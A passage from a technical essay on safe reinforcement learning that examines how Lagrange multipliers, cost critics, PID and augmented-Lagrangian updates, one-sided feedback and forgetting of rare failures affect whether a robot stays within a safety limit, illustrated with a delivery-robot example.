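At every gradient step, Wu and colleagues' algorithm draws a batch from the replay buffer and adjusts $\lambda$ according to the critics' predicted cost for that batch. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) trains a critic to predict a distribution of costs and uses the average of its upper tail to adjust the weight on safety. The system in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ using a moving average of cost estimates from small batches.

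Stooke and colleagues update $\lambda$ from the undiscounted cost of whole episodes. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* trains its policy with a critic but updates $\lambda$ from sampled totals of the original constraint, a choice it describes as important for satisfying that constraint. In OmniSafe (2023), the SAC-Lagrangian code updates $\lambda$ from the logged episode cost, while the policy loss multiplies $\lambda$ by the critic's output. OmniSafe also uses the logged cost in its Lagrangian version of PPO, a common on-policy algorithm. The FSRL library updates $\lambda$ from costs collected during training. The SAC-based baselines in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) also update $\lambda$ from measured costs.

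An algorithm's name therefore does not reliably show whether it updates $\lambda$ from estimated or measured costs, especially for off-policy methods. Wu and colleagues' warning that a wrong estimate produces a wrong $\lambda$ applies directly to designs that use the estimate for this update. In designs that use measured costs, an error in the estimate affects $\lambda$ only if it first changes what the policy does.

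Estimate-driven designs also need a limit on the same scale as the critic's estimates. The policy in the bootstrapping example had a total cost of 25 per episode but a discounted cost of about 2.5. If the algorithm compared the discounted cost with an undiscounted limit of 25, $\lambda$ would drop to zero even with a perfect critic.

### The robot with a critic that is too optimistic

Suppose the critic puts the short cut's fall probability at 0.02 instead of 0.05 and is right about the corridor. The error might come from the minimisation bias described above or from missing data. For this example, assume that it persists. The policy relies on the critic in both designs, so its choice depends on

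$$1 - 0.001\lambda \quad\text{against}\quad 2 - 0.02\lambda .$$

The scores are equal at $\lambda = 1/0.019$, about 53. An estimate-driven $\lambda$ stops moving, on average, when the estimated cost reaches the limit:

$$0.001\,(1-p) + 0.02\,p = 0.01, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 9/19 .$$

The robot takes the short cut on 47% of trips and falls on 2.4% of all trips, over twice the 1% limit. If $\lambda$ instead follows the measured cost, it keeps rising while falls exceed the limit and also reaches about 53. At that value, the measured cost brings the robot back to taking the short cut on 18% of trips.

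The multiplier ends at the same value in both designs, so its final value does not show whether the robot stays within the limit. The table gives results for other errors, with the short cut's true fall probability fixed at 0.05.

| Critic's estimate for the short cut | Estimate-driven $\lambda$ | Trips by the short cut | True falls per trip | Measurement-driven $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 0 | 100% | 0.050 | 125 |
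| 0.02 | 53 | 47% | 0.024 | 53 |
| 0.05 | 20.4 | 18% | 0.010 | 20.4 |
| 0.10 | 10.1 | 9% | 0.005 | 10.1 |

When the design uses measured cost, the robot takes the short cut on 18% of trips in every row. The top row shows the most dangerous case for a design that uses estimated cost. The estimate for even the riskiest route is below the limit, so the constraint appears to hold whatever the robot does, and $\lambda$ falls to zero.

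The measurement-driven $\lambda$ can correct that error only if it can reach 125, and many implementations cap it. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* caps it at 100 for its baselines, and *RBGA* (2026), which trains robot hands, caps it at 5. These caps apply to different tasks and units, but a cap of 100 would leave this robot on the short cut permanently.

### What measured cost cannot repair

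Measured cost gives the total harm the policy caused. The policy still depends on the critic to identify which actions caused that harm, and $\lambda$ scales all of the critic's predictions equally.

Suppose a trip offers two optional shortcuts, each worth an extra reward of 1. One adds 0.05 falls and the other 0.001, but the critic swaps the two figures. When $\lambda$ rises past 20, the robot gives up the safer shortcut and keeps the riskier one. Measured cost hardly changes and is still above the limit, so $\lambda$ keeps rising until it reaches 1,000. The robot then takes the riskier shortcut on 20% of trips and never takes the safer one. This meets the limit, but the robot earns an extra 0.2 per trip instead of the 1.18 it could earn with a correct critic. If the critic estimated the riskier shortcut's cost as zero, no value of $\lambda$ would make the robot give it up.

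Some methods learn a separate multiplier for each state. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), such a multiplier can reflect when a state that was once safe under some policy is no longer safe under the current one. But an episode's total cost does not show which state's multiplier should rise, so these methods again depend on predictions for individual states.

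*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* reports a critic failing while $\lambda$ is updated from measured cost. The true discounted cost in its baseline experiments had to lie between 0 and 100. Without a floor at zero, the cost critic's output fell to about −800 and the agent's reward collapsed. According to the paper, this happened because the policy minimises $\lambda Q_C$, which has no lower bound if the critic's output has none. Flooring the output at zero rules out impossible negative values, but the critic can still predict zero cost for a dangerous action.

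Measurement also takes time, because the cost of an episode is known only when it ends, and an off-policy algorithm may have updated the policy many times by then. Averaging over more episodes reduces the noise but adds to the delay. The same paper's baselines use only the latest episode for speed-limit tasks and average over ten episodes for navigation tasks.

This trade-off is worse when harm is rarer. At the robot's best mixture, 200 trips contain two falls on average, and about 13% of such batches contain none. The measured cost has a standard deviation of 0.007, compared with a limit of 0.01. If all the probabilities and the limit were a hundred times smaller, 98% of batches would contain no fall, and $\lambda$ would decrease after each one. The measured cost of a batch with one fall would be 50 times the limit. Measuring the fall rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 falls, or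 10,000 trips in the original example and a million in the rarer one.

A critic can use more data than a direct cost measurement because it retains what it learned from earlier batches and can use unfinished episodes. Its estimate may therefore be less noisy, but it may also be biased. More averaging reduces the noise in a measured cost but does not remove the critic's bias.

### Oscillation and PID control

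$\lambda$ can swing even when the cost figure is exact. It keeps rising as long as cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost falls to the limit. The policy then keeps becoming more cautious until $\lambda$ has fallen far enough, and by then it has given up more reward than necessary. The reverse happens when cost rises again. Stooke and colleagues observed the resulting quarter-cycle lag between cost and $\lambda$, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. The standard update of $\lambda$ is an integral controller because it responds only to the accumulated error.

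Their remedy, PID control, adds a response to the present error and one to its rate of change:

$$\lambda_k = \max\{0,\; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \partial_k\}.$$

$\Delta_k = \hat J_C - d$ is the current excess over the limit, $I_k$ is the running sum of past excesses (never below zero), and $\partial_k$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell. The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. When cost drops, the proportional term lowers $\lambda$ at once, even if the accumulated sum is still high. The derivative term raises $\lambda$ when cost is climbing towards the limit. The integral term is still needed to remove any persistent excess. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the formula reduces to the standard update.

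Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. The standard update produced oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most environments, which proportional control damped. On a task where a four-legged robot had to press buttons, derivative control also removed the overshoot. A larger integral gain alone could suppress the swings, but it made $\lambda$ jump between extremes and reduced the reward.

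Other comparisons are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and a standard Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated-car task, the average cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without, but the 99th percentile was 83 with it and 64 without. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates unknown influences on cost and compensates for them. It reports less oscillation than earlier methods and shows that the standard and PID updates have the form of special cases of its own update.

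All these controllers push the cost value they receive toward the limit, whether or not that value is correct. If the robot's controller receives the critic's estimate of 0.02 for the short cut, PID control may reach the mixture with 47% short cuts more smoothly, but the robot will still fall on 2.4% of trips. The derivative term also amplifies noise, and Stooke and colleagues smoothed both it and the proportional term.

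### The augmented Lagrangian

Wu and colleagues stabilise training by changing the policy's objective. They add a quadratic penalty to the usual Lagrangian. Writing $\hat C$ for the estimated average cost and $\kappa$ for the strength of the penalty, the policy maximises

$$\hat J_R - \lambda\,(\hat C - d) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\,(\hat C - d)^2 \qquad\text{if } \hat C > d - \lambda/\kappa,$$

and $\hat J_R$ alone if the estimated cost is lower than that. The effect on the policy gradient is to replace $\lambda$ with

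$$\tilde\lambda = \max\{0,\; \lambda + \kappa\,(\hat C - d)\}.$$

The penalty on the policy becomes larger than $\lambda$ as soon as the cost is above the limit, and smaller than $\lambda$ as soon as the cost is below it, even if $\lambda$ has not yet come down. If the robot is in the corridor with $\lambda = 25$ and $\kappa = 1{,}000$, the cost is 0.009 below the limit, so $\tilde\lambda$ is 16 and the policy can start to favour the short cut again before $\lambda$ falls below 20.4.

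The penalty also resolves the tie between mixtures at $\lambda = 1/0.049$. With a correct critic, the augmented score there is

$$1.184 - \frac{\kappa}{2}\,(0.049)^2\,\Bigl(p - \frac{9}{49}\Bigr)^2,$$

which has a single maximum at the best mixture, with short cuts on 18% of trips.

For the general case, Wu and colleagues define an energy from the speeds at which the policy and $\lambda$ change. They prove that if $\kappa$ is large enough, this energy falls steadily near a locally optimal policy, so both updates slow down there. The proof assumes continuous time and certain regularity conditions at the optimum. In their experiments, removing the penalty caused severe oscillation and worsened both reward and cost. Raising $\kappa$ reduced the oscillation but slowed the improvement in reward. They set $\kappa$ to 10 on most tasks and up to 1,000 on a few.

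The quadratic term does not correct a biased estimate. With a value of 0.02 for the short cut, the robot would still stabilise at 47% short cuts. Wu and colleagues therefore combine the term with a deliberately raised cost estimate. When they kept the quadratic term but removed the increase, violations rose significantly, and on two navigation tasks the policy never came to satisfy the limit.

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that adding a proportional term to the update of $\lambda$ is equivalent to using the augmented Lagrangian. The result holds when the algorithm takes one gradient step on the policy for each update of $\lambda$, as is common in deep learning. Outside that setting, the paper recommends the explicit penalty because the proportional update may miss some local solutions.

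### The learning speeds that convergence proofs assume

The critic, the policy and $\lambda$ all change during training, and each depends on the other two. Convergence proofs simplify the problem by assuming that the three change at very different speeds. Borkar showed in 2005 that $\lambda$ converges to its optimal value if the policy and the value function change faster than $\lambda$ does (recounted in Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

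*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* updates the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and $\lambda$ slowest. The step sizes shrink over time, and the ratio of each slower step size to the next faster one must tend to zero. Each sequence of step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that learning does not stop too early, and a finite sum of squares, so that the effect of noise fades. For example, after $k$ updates the step sizes could be $k^{-0.6}$ for the critic, $k^{-0.8}$ for the policy and $k^{-1}$ for $\lambda$.

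The proof then deals with one component at a time. The policy and $\lambda$ are almost constant from one critic update to the next, so the critic converges to the correct values for the current policy. The policy can then adapt to the current $\lambda$ using an accurate critic, and $\lambda$ responds to a policy that has finished adapting. The paper concludes that the algorithm converges to a policy within the limit. This conclusion also requires every local minimum of the discounted cost to satisfy the original constraint, because the policy updates use the discounted cost while the $\lambda$ updates use the original constraint.

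If the critic lags, its estimates describe an earlier policy. Suppose the robot's true cost rises by 0.001 per update and the critic closes a tenth of the gap at each update. The estimate settles 0.009 below the true cost, so the true cost is already 0.019 when the estimate reaches the limit of 0.01. If $\lambda$ is updated from the estimate, it falls or stays at zero until then. When cost later declines, $\lambda$ keeps rising after the true cost has dropped below the limit. Updating $\lambda$ from measured cost avoids this error in $\lambda$, but the policy gradient still uses the outdated critic.

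*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* trains one critic on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, so every change in $\lambda$ makes the critic's predictions slightly out of date. Stooke and colleagues use separate critics for reward and cost because their $\lambda$ may change quickly.

Practice often departs from the theory. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* itself gave the critic half the policy's learning rate in its experiments. With a limit of 25% on average motor torque, its six simulated robots ended between 15.2% and 26.7%, so the assumed order of learning rates is evidently not necessary for a roughly correct result when $\lambda$ follows measured cost. By contrast, the navigation baselines in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* use a policy learning rate 200 times smaller than the critic's, and raising it sixtyfold reduced the reward on one task to about zero.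 The critic's lag may have been the cause, but the paper does not isolate that effect.

Slow changes in $\lambda$ also make training less safe. Stooke and colleagues note that the agent may go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. A faster controller can shorten that period, but the proofs that assume a slowly changing multiplier then no longer apply.

### How the update rules compare

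In a study revised in 2026, Spoor and colleagues compared the standard update with PID control and with a fixed $\lambda$. They used PPO on eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four with a speed limit. For each task they first trained policies with 25 fixed values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10 to find the best reward available at each level of cost. From these results they chose a fixed $\lambda$ for each cost limit. They set limits of 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for the speed tasks, and trained every configuration with ten random seeds for 35 million steps.

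At a cost limit of 25, the best fixed $\lambda$ ranged from 0.73 to 4.33 across tasks, even though Spoor and colleagues had scaled the gradients to make the values comparable. No update rule was best throughout, and the best method for a task often changed with the limit. The standard update kept average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, while PID control and the fixed $\lambda$ each did so in nine. Among the methods that met the limit, the standard update earned the most reward in seven cases, PID control in six and the fixed $\lambda$ in two. In the remaining case, all three exceeded the limit.

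The standard update is driven by measured cost, and when it failed, its average cost was at most 11% above the limit. PID control failed by much more on one navigation task, where its cost was 27.5 against a limit of 10. This may be because Spoor and colleagues used a single configuration, with no derivative term and an integral gain of 0.0001. At that gain, an excess of 17.5 adds about 3 to $\lambda$ over the 1,750 updates of a full run, while the best fixed $\lambda$ for that task and limit was 4.67. The study therefore shows that PID control does not reliably help at common settings, but leaves open how well a tuned controller would do.

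Costs also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. On one speed task with a limit of 400, the fixed $\lambda$ gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Spoor and colleagues suggest that practitioners might train with a stricter limit than the one they need to meet. They also ran a small comparison of PPO and SAC on one navigation task. PPO achieved the better trade-off between reward and cost, and errors in updating $\lambda$ cannot explain the difference because $\lambda$ was fixed in every run.

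## Which errors the policy's own data correct, keep or bring back

Experience readily corrects a cost critic that underestimates a danger, but it may never correct one that overestimates it. Suppose the delivery robot's critic vetoes any route with an estimated fall risk above 0.01. A new route has a true risk of 0.05, but the critic's estimate is 0.005 and carries the weight of one fall in 200 trips, perhaps because the route resembles one the robot knows well. The robot takes the route. After $n$ trips, the expected number of falls gives an estimate of

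$$\frac{1 + 0.05\,n}{200 + n},$$

which reaches 0.01 after 25 trips and an average of 1.25 falls. Falls come in whole numbers, and a single one leaves the estimate just under the limit. In practice the second fall usually triggers the veto, and it comes on the 40th trip on average.

Now suppose another route has a true risk of 0.005, but the critic estimates it at 0.05. The robot never takes this route, so it collects no data that would correct the estimate. It permanently loses a useful route, whereas the first error led to only a fall or two before the data corrected it. It is safer for overestimates of risk to persist than underestimates, but if the critic wrongly rules out enough routes, the robot can do little.

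A Lagrange multiplier weakens the asymmetry. Suppose the robot avoids the safe route only because $\lambda$ times the route's estimated cost is too high. If the robot's average cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ decreases. If the route earns 2 and the corridor 1, the robot tries the route again once $\lambda$ drops below 20.4, falls less often than predicted, and the cost estimate decreases. But if other routes bring the robot's average cost up to the limit, $\lambda$ stays high and the overestimate remains.

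### One-sided feedback

Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000), in *Apple Tasting*, analysed a learner that sees apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For the robot, tasting means taking a route, and a rotten apple is a route that is too dangerous. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in a paper also called *Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter, which gets no correction when users never check the messages it removed.

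Helmbold and colleagues start from an ordinary learner that finds out the truth about every apple. It tastes at most $M_+$ rotten apples and discards at most $M_-$ good ones. They convert it into a learner for one-sided feedback that makes, over $T$ apples, an expected number of mistakes of at most

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}.$$

The first term is the same as with full feedback, because the learner discovers a rotten apple as soon as it tastes one. The second term comes from errors that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose the learner tastes, with probability $p$, each apple it would normally discard. This adds at most $pT$ tastings of rotten apples on average. For each of the $M_-$ errors, the learner discards about $1/p$ good apples before it tastes one and corrects itself. The sum $pT + M_-/p$ is smallest at $p = \sqrt{M_-/T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{TM_-}$.

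With 10,000 apples and $M_- = 4$, the learner should taste 2% of the apples it would discard. The second term is then 400 mistakes, compared with four under full feedback. Half of the 400 are deliberate tastings of rotten apples. If the robot made 200 deliberate trips on vetoed routes and the true fall risk on each route were 0.05, it would fall about ten times.

How much one-sided feedback matters depends on which errors are possible. In an example from Raman and colleagues, exactly one variety of apple is rotten, so the learner can taste everything and will make a single mistake. In another, exactly one variety is good. A learner with full feedback then makes at most one mistake, but with one-sided feedback the number of mistakes grows with $\sqrt{T}$. Similarly, a robot with many safe routes and one dangerous one can find the dangerous one by using them all, but a robot with many dangerous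 routes has to risk falls to find the safe one. Raman and colleagues prove that when some rule in the learner's repertoire labels every apple correctly, the worst-case number of mistakes under one-sided feedback stays constant, grows as $\sqrt{T}$ or grows as $T$. Growth as $\sqrt{T}$ does not occur with full feedback.

They also cover noisy labels, which are closer to the robot's case. The learner then makes between $\sqrt{LT/8}$ and $3\sqrt{LT\log T}$ more mistakes than the best rule, where $L$ measures the complexity of the set of rules. Learning from noisy labels is about this slow even with full feedback, so one-sided feedback makes it only slightly slower in the worst case.

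These guarantees require the learner to explore, though not necessarily at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives the first widely applicable learner without randomisation, with a mistake bound of order $\sqrt{LT\log T}$ when the labels are noise-free. One of the algorithms in *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* calculates the uncertainty of its prediction and uses it to choose when to taste an apple for information.

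The numerical bounds for apple tasting do not apply to a cost critic, for three reasons. They count a fall and a missed short cut as equally bad. One taste shows whether an apple was rotten, but one safe trip provides almost no evidence about a 5% risk. The robot's route also determines which states it reaches next, while the next apple does not depend on what the learner did with the last one. The underlying problem still applies, because a robot that never acts against its critic's veto gets no direct evidence that the veto was wrong.

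### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) described a related bias in people and organisations in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Learners repeat what has gone well, so they seldom return to an option that at first looked worse than it was. This biases them against risky and novel options, even if they don't dislike risk. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids even cold ones.

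The bias can arise without complete avoidance, as Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In his simplest example, payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The average of all its observations is −0.141 in expectation and is negative 58.7% of the time. This happens because the extra observations pull a positive initial average much closer to 0 than a negative one. In expectation, an initial average of 1 shrinks to about 0.17, while one of −1 shrinks only to −0.67.

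Denrell proves that for any payoff distribution, the final average is too low in expectation whenever a better first impression leads to a larger second sample. The bias reverses for costs, so a robot that uses a route more after a good start will overestimate its risk on average. The result also holds for a learner that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation, much as a critic does when it learns from observed totals. The bias fades as the number of observations grows.

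Because falls are rare, the errors are very uneven. Suppose many robots each try a route 20 times, and the true risk of a fall is 0.005 per trip. Robots that fall at least once then abandon the route for good, and the others keep using it for thousands of trips. About 90% of the robots end up with nearly the right estimate. The other 10% keep an estimate of at least 0.05, ten times the true risk. The average estimate over all the robots is about 0.0095, nearly double the true risk, although every robot has correctly averaged its own record.

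This bias has the opposite sign to the one from minimisation, and both can be present at once. The cost estimate for the route the robot chooses tends to be too low, while the average estimate over all routes tends to be too high. The average is too high because the robot stops collecting data on routes whose cost the critic overestimates. Testing the critic on the current policy's actions would miss these overestimates.

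Even a learner that weighs its evidence correctly can show a weaker form of the effect. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners who start from a correct prior distribution and take sample size into account have no bias on average. But with normal payoffs and a normal prior, more than half of them end up with an estimate below the prior mean if they sample more after a good start.

Denrell's learner keeps an average for a single option. A neural network shares its parameters across all routes, so experience in the corridor can raise or lower its estimate for the short cut. This may correct an overestimate without the policy taking the short cut, but it may also erase a correct warning.

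### Critics that are stable but wrong

A prediction can change the data that someone later uses to test it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default, charges a high interest rate and thereby makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for the model's loss on an observation $Z$. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that its own use produces:

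$$\theta_{\text{PS}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Retraining a performatively stable model on the data that its use produces does not change it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

A vetoing critic can be wrong and still be stable under retraining. Suppose it estimates the risk of each route separately. Its estimate for the corridor is correct at 0.001, but its estimate for a short cut is 0.05 when the true risk is 0.005. The robot keeps to the corridor, so all the new data come from there and retraining changes neither estimate. Any other estimate above 0.01 for the short cut would be just as stable. The later overview *Performative Prediction* (2023) states that the data at a stable point "do not refute the optimality of the model".

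Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, so that it curves upwards by at least $\gamma$ in every direction. It must also be smooth, so that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the parameters or the data change. A change of size $\delta$ in the parameters must shift the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon\delta$, with $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If any condition fails, retraining may not converge. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the theorem with the same restriction.

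The vetoing critic breaks two of these conditions. Its loss is flat with respect to its estimate for an unused route. And if that estimate moves from 0.0101 to 0.0099, the robot may switch all its trips to the short cut, so a tiny change in the parameters can cause a large change in the data. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that such a critic converges, or that there is only one point it could converge to.

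Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with no stable point. The outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates forever between predictions of 0 and 1. A cost critic can behave similarly if it loses its estimates for unused routes. For example, a penalty on large parameters makes the loss strongly convex, but also pulls the estimated cost of an unused short cut towards zero. The robot then returns to the short cut, falls, and avoids it until the estimate shrinks again.

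A stable point can also be far from the best one. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between stable and optimal parameters by $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ when the loss is strongly convex and changes at a rate of at most $L_z$ as the data change. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the stable point is arbitrarily worse than the optimum, and one in which retraining converges to the worst available model. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining reaches a stable point in a wider range of problems if it uses data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one. The resulting model may still be inaccurate on actions that none of the deployments tried.

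The theory only partly fits a cost critic. It assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but the robot's data also depend on its reward estimates and on $\lambda$. It also measures the accuracy of predictions but not what the robot achieves. A critic that ruled out every route would never record a fall or make a wrong prediction, but the robot would deliver nothing.

Designers often use a critic to evaluate actions outside its training data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot whose safety critic learns from a policy meant only to avoid failure, for example by never grasping a bag. The critic must then evaluate a different policy that does the actual task, such as dragging the bag along a table, but the critic's training data contains very few such actions.

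*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports failures that fit this explanation. Its agent pursues goals under one policy and hands control to a pre-trained safety policy when the critics predict danger. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, every mistake in the analysed setting happened after the handover. In a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly just beforehand, which suggests that they had little training data on those states. The number of mistakes also depended on the pre-training. With one safety policy the agent made no mistakes in three runs, and with the worst it made more than 25.

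### How rare failures delay correction

If failures are rare, an underestimate of risk may last a long time even when the robot acts on it. At a true risk of 1 in 1,000 per episode, the probability of no failures in 500 episodes is $0.999^{500}$, or 61%, while one or more failures would give an estimate of at least 0.002, twice the true value. The robot needs about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

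If the critic relied on this record alone and vetoed anything above 0.0015, it would ban the action in 39% of cases, although the true risk is within the limit. The robot would then gather no further evidence about the action. In the other cases, the estimate of zero would be too low, but the robot would keep taking the action and eventually correct the estimate.

When falls are rarer, correcting an underestimate takes about the same number of falls but many more trips. If the true risk, the estimate and the limit in the opening example were all a hundred times smaller, and the estimate were based on one fall in 20,000 trips, the estimate would still reach the limit after an average of 1.25 falls, but this would take 2,500 trips instead of 25. An algorithm may update the policy hundreds of times during those trips, so the critic has to learn about the route from the trips of many different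 policies.

A critic can also have no examples of several failure modes even when the measured failure rate is close to the true rate. Suppose a total risk of 1 in 1,000 per episode is divided equally among ten failure modes. After 10,000 episodes, the critic has about ten failures to learn from, but on average 3.7 of the ten modes have not occurred.

Training makes failures rarer still. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn the video game Pong and blocked it whenever it tried to move its paddle into a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. A network trained on these interventions later took over the blocking. During about four hours of supervision, the agent tried to enter the zone in one observation out of 166, which gave 120 examples. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, the rate fell to about one in 100,000. Saunders and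 colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days.

### How a network forgets a danger

A critic can lose what it has learned about a danger. A table with a separate entry for each state and action keeps its entry for the short cut until a new trip changes it. A neural network uses the same parameters everywhere, so every update on corridor data may also shift its estimate for the short cut. If the training data no longer include falls on the short cut, no error signal corrects that shift. The estimate is likely to drift downwards because almost all the remaining examples are safe.

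*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) examines this problem in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of each action with a neural network. An agent with a good policy rarely meets catastrophes, so they make up a shrinking share of its data. A replay buffer that holds only recent experience eventually discards them. Sampling evenly from all past experience only slows the decline. If the robot fell ten times early on and has since made 100,000 trips, only one stored trip in 10,000 contains a fall, and a training batch of 256 trips includes one about once in 40 batches. Increasing the penalty for catastrophes does not help once the examples are gone.

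Lipton and colleagues trained a separate network, the fear model, to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a fixed number of steps, called the fear radius. After a catastrophe, the states within that radius go into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer. Each training batch takes half its examples from each buffer, so danger states make up half of the training data however rare they become. The agent's learning target for each step is the usual target minus $\lambda F(s')$, where $F(s')$ is the fear model's output for the next state and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight, not a Lagrange multiplier.

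Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to expose the forgetting. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but dies if it goes over the edge. An ordinary DQN quickly learned to stay safe, then began always moving uphill. With the fear model, every agent stopped dying within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, where the agent must keep a pole upright and the cart on the screen, the ordinary DQN settled at a constant rate of catastrophes and the fear model again did far better. With a fear radius of five steps, the warning came too late to keep the pole from falling, so they used a radius of 20.

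The results on three Atari video games, with each lost life counted as a catastrophe, were more mixed. The fear model increased the reward on all three. It reduced catastrophes on Asteroids and let the agent learn Freeway, on which the ordinary DQN never scored, but on Seaquest the catastrophe rate stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that trading lives for points may have been worthwhile for the agent. A fixed penalty allows this, whereas a Lagrange multiplier updated from measured cost would have kept rising as long as deaths exceeded a limit.

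Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states more often when they trained the ordinary DQN, but this brought no improvement. They conclude that the agent needs to recognise the dangerous states that come before a catastrophe. The gains therefore cannot all come from better memory of failures, and some may come from the earlier warning or the additional penalty.

Their theory includes a bound on the reward that the agent loses because its fear model is imperfect. The main version treats the training data as if they came from the policy that will use the model. An appendix drops this assumption, because each fear model learns from the states visited under its predecessor. It adds the term

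$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}\int \bigl|\omega_{t+1}(s)-\omega_t(s)\bigr|\,ds,$$

where $\omega_t$ is the distribution of states that the agent visits under fear model $t$, and $\gamma_{\text{plan}}$ is the discount factor it plans with. Lipton and colleagues expect the difference between successive distributions to shrink as training proceeds. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma_{\text{plan}} = 0.99$, the factor in front of the integral is 50. Average reward in their analysis lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is useless if more than 1% of the visits move to different states between updates. A robot that switches from the corridor to the short cut moves nearly all of them.

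Saunders and colleagues tested for forgetting more directly. Their Pong agent received a large penalty for every attempt to enter the forbidden zone, but it kept trying at a low rate. The randomness of its policy or continued learning could have caused this, so they varied both. The table shows the average number of attempts per episode.

| How the agent chose actions | Learning continued | Learning stopped |
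|---|---|---|
| At random, with the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent's attempts at catastrophic actions became rarer only when learning stopped. They became more frequent when it always chose the most probable action while still learning, which suggests that randomness was not the main cause. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability that its policy assigned to a catastrophic action still varied between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3. This is strong evidence that continued training can undo a learned avoidance. However, the evidence comes from the policy network of one agent in one game, and a separate cost critic might forget faster or more slowly.

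### Keeping failures in a separate buffer

Separate buffers for safe and unsafe experience have since become common. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) split the replay buffer of an agent that also learned to imitate human blocking decisions. It had far fewer catastrophes than an agent without human intervention, which they attribute to the split buffer. But the blocking itself prevented some catastrophes, so the comparison does not show how much the buffer contributed.

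Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use the same design in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. Their critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for the next 25 time steps (half a second). They argue that as the policy improves, a critic trained on a single buffer would adapt to mostly safe data and forget earlier failure modes, so every batch contains a fixed share of unsafe examples. The full method kept the robot upright more often than two baselines when its actions were noisy or it was pushed. The main experiments vary only the length of the prediction horizon, so they do not show how much the buffer contributed.

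Sampling safe and unsafe states at a fixed ratio can make the critic's output differ from the true risk. Suppose 1% of the robot's recorded states come shortly before a fall, and the critic trains on equal numbers of safe and unsafe states. A state with a true fall risk of 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99. Equal sampling multiplies the odds by 99, so the critic learns to output 0.5. If the designer compares this output with a limit of 0.01, the critic will veto nearly everything. Dividing the predicted odds by the same factor corrects this, but it requires an estimate of how common unsafe states really are. Lipton and colleagues could skip this step because they used the output only as a penalty with an adjustable weight.

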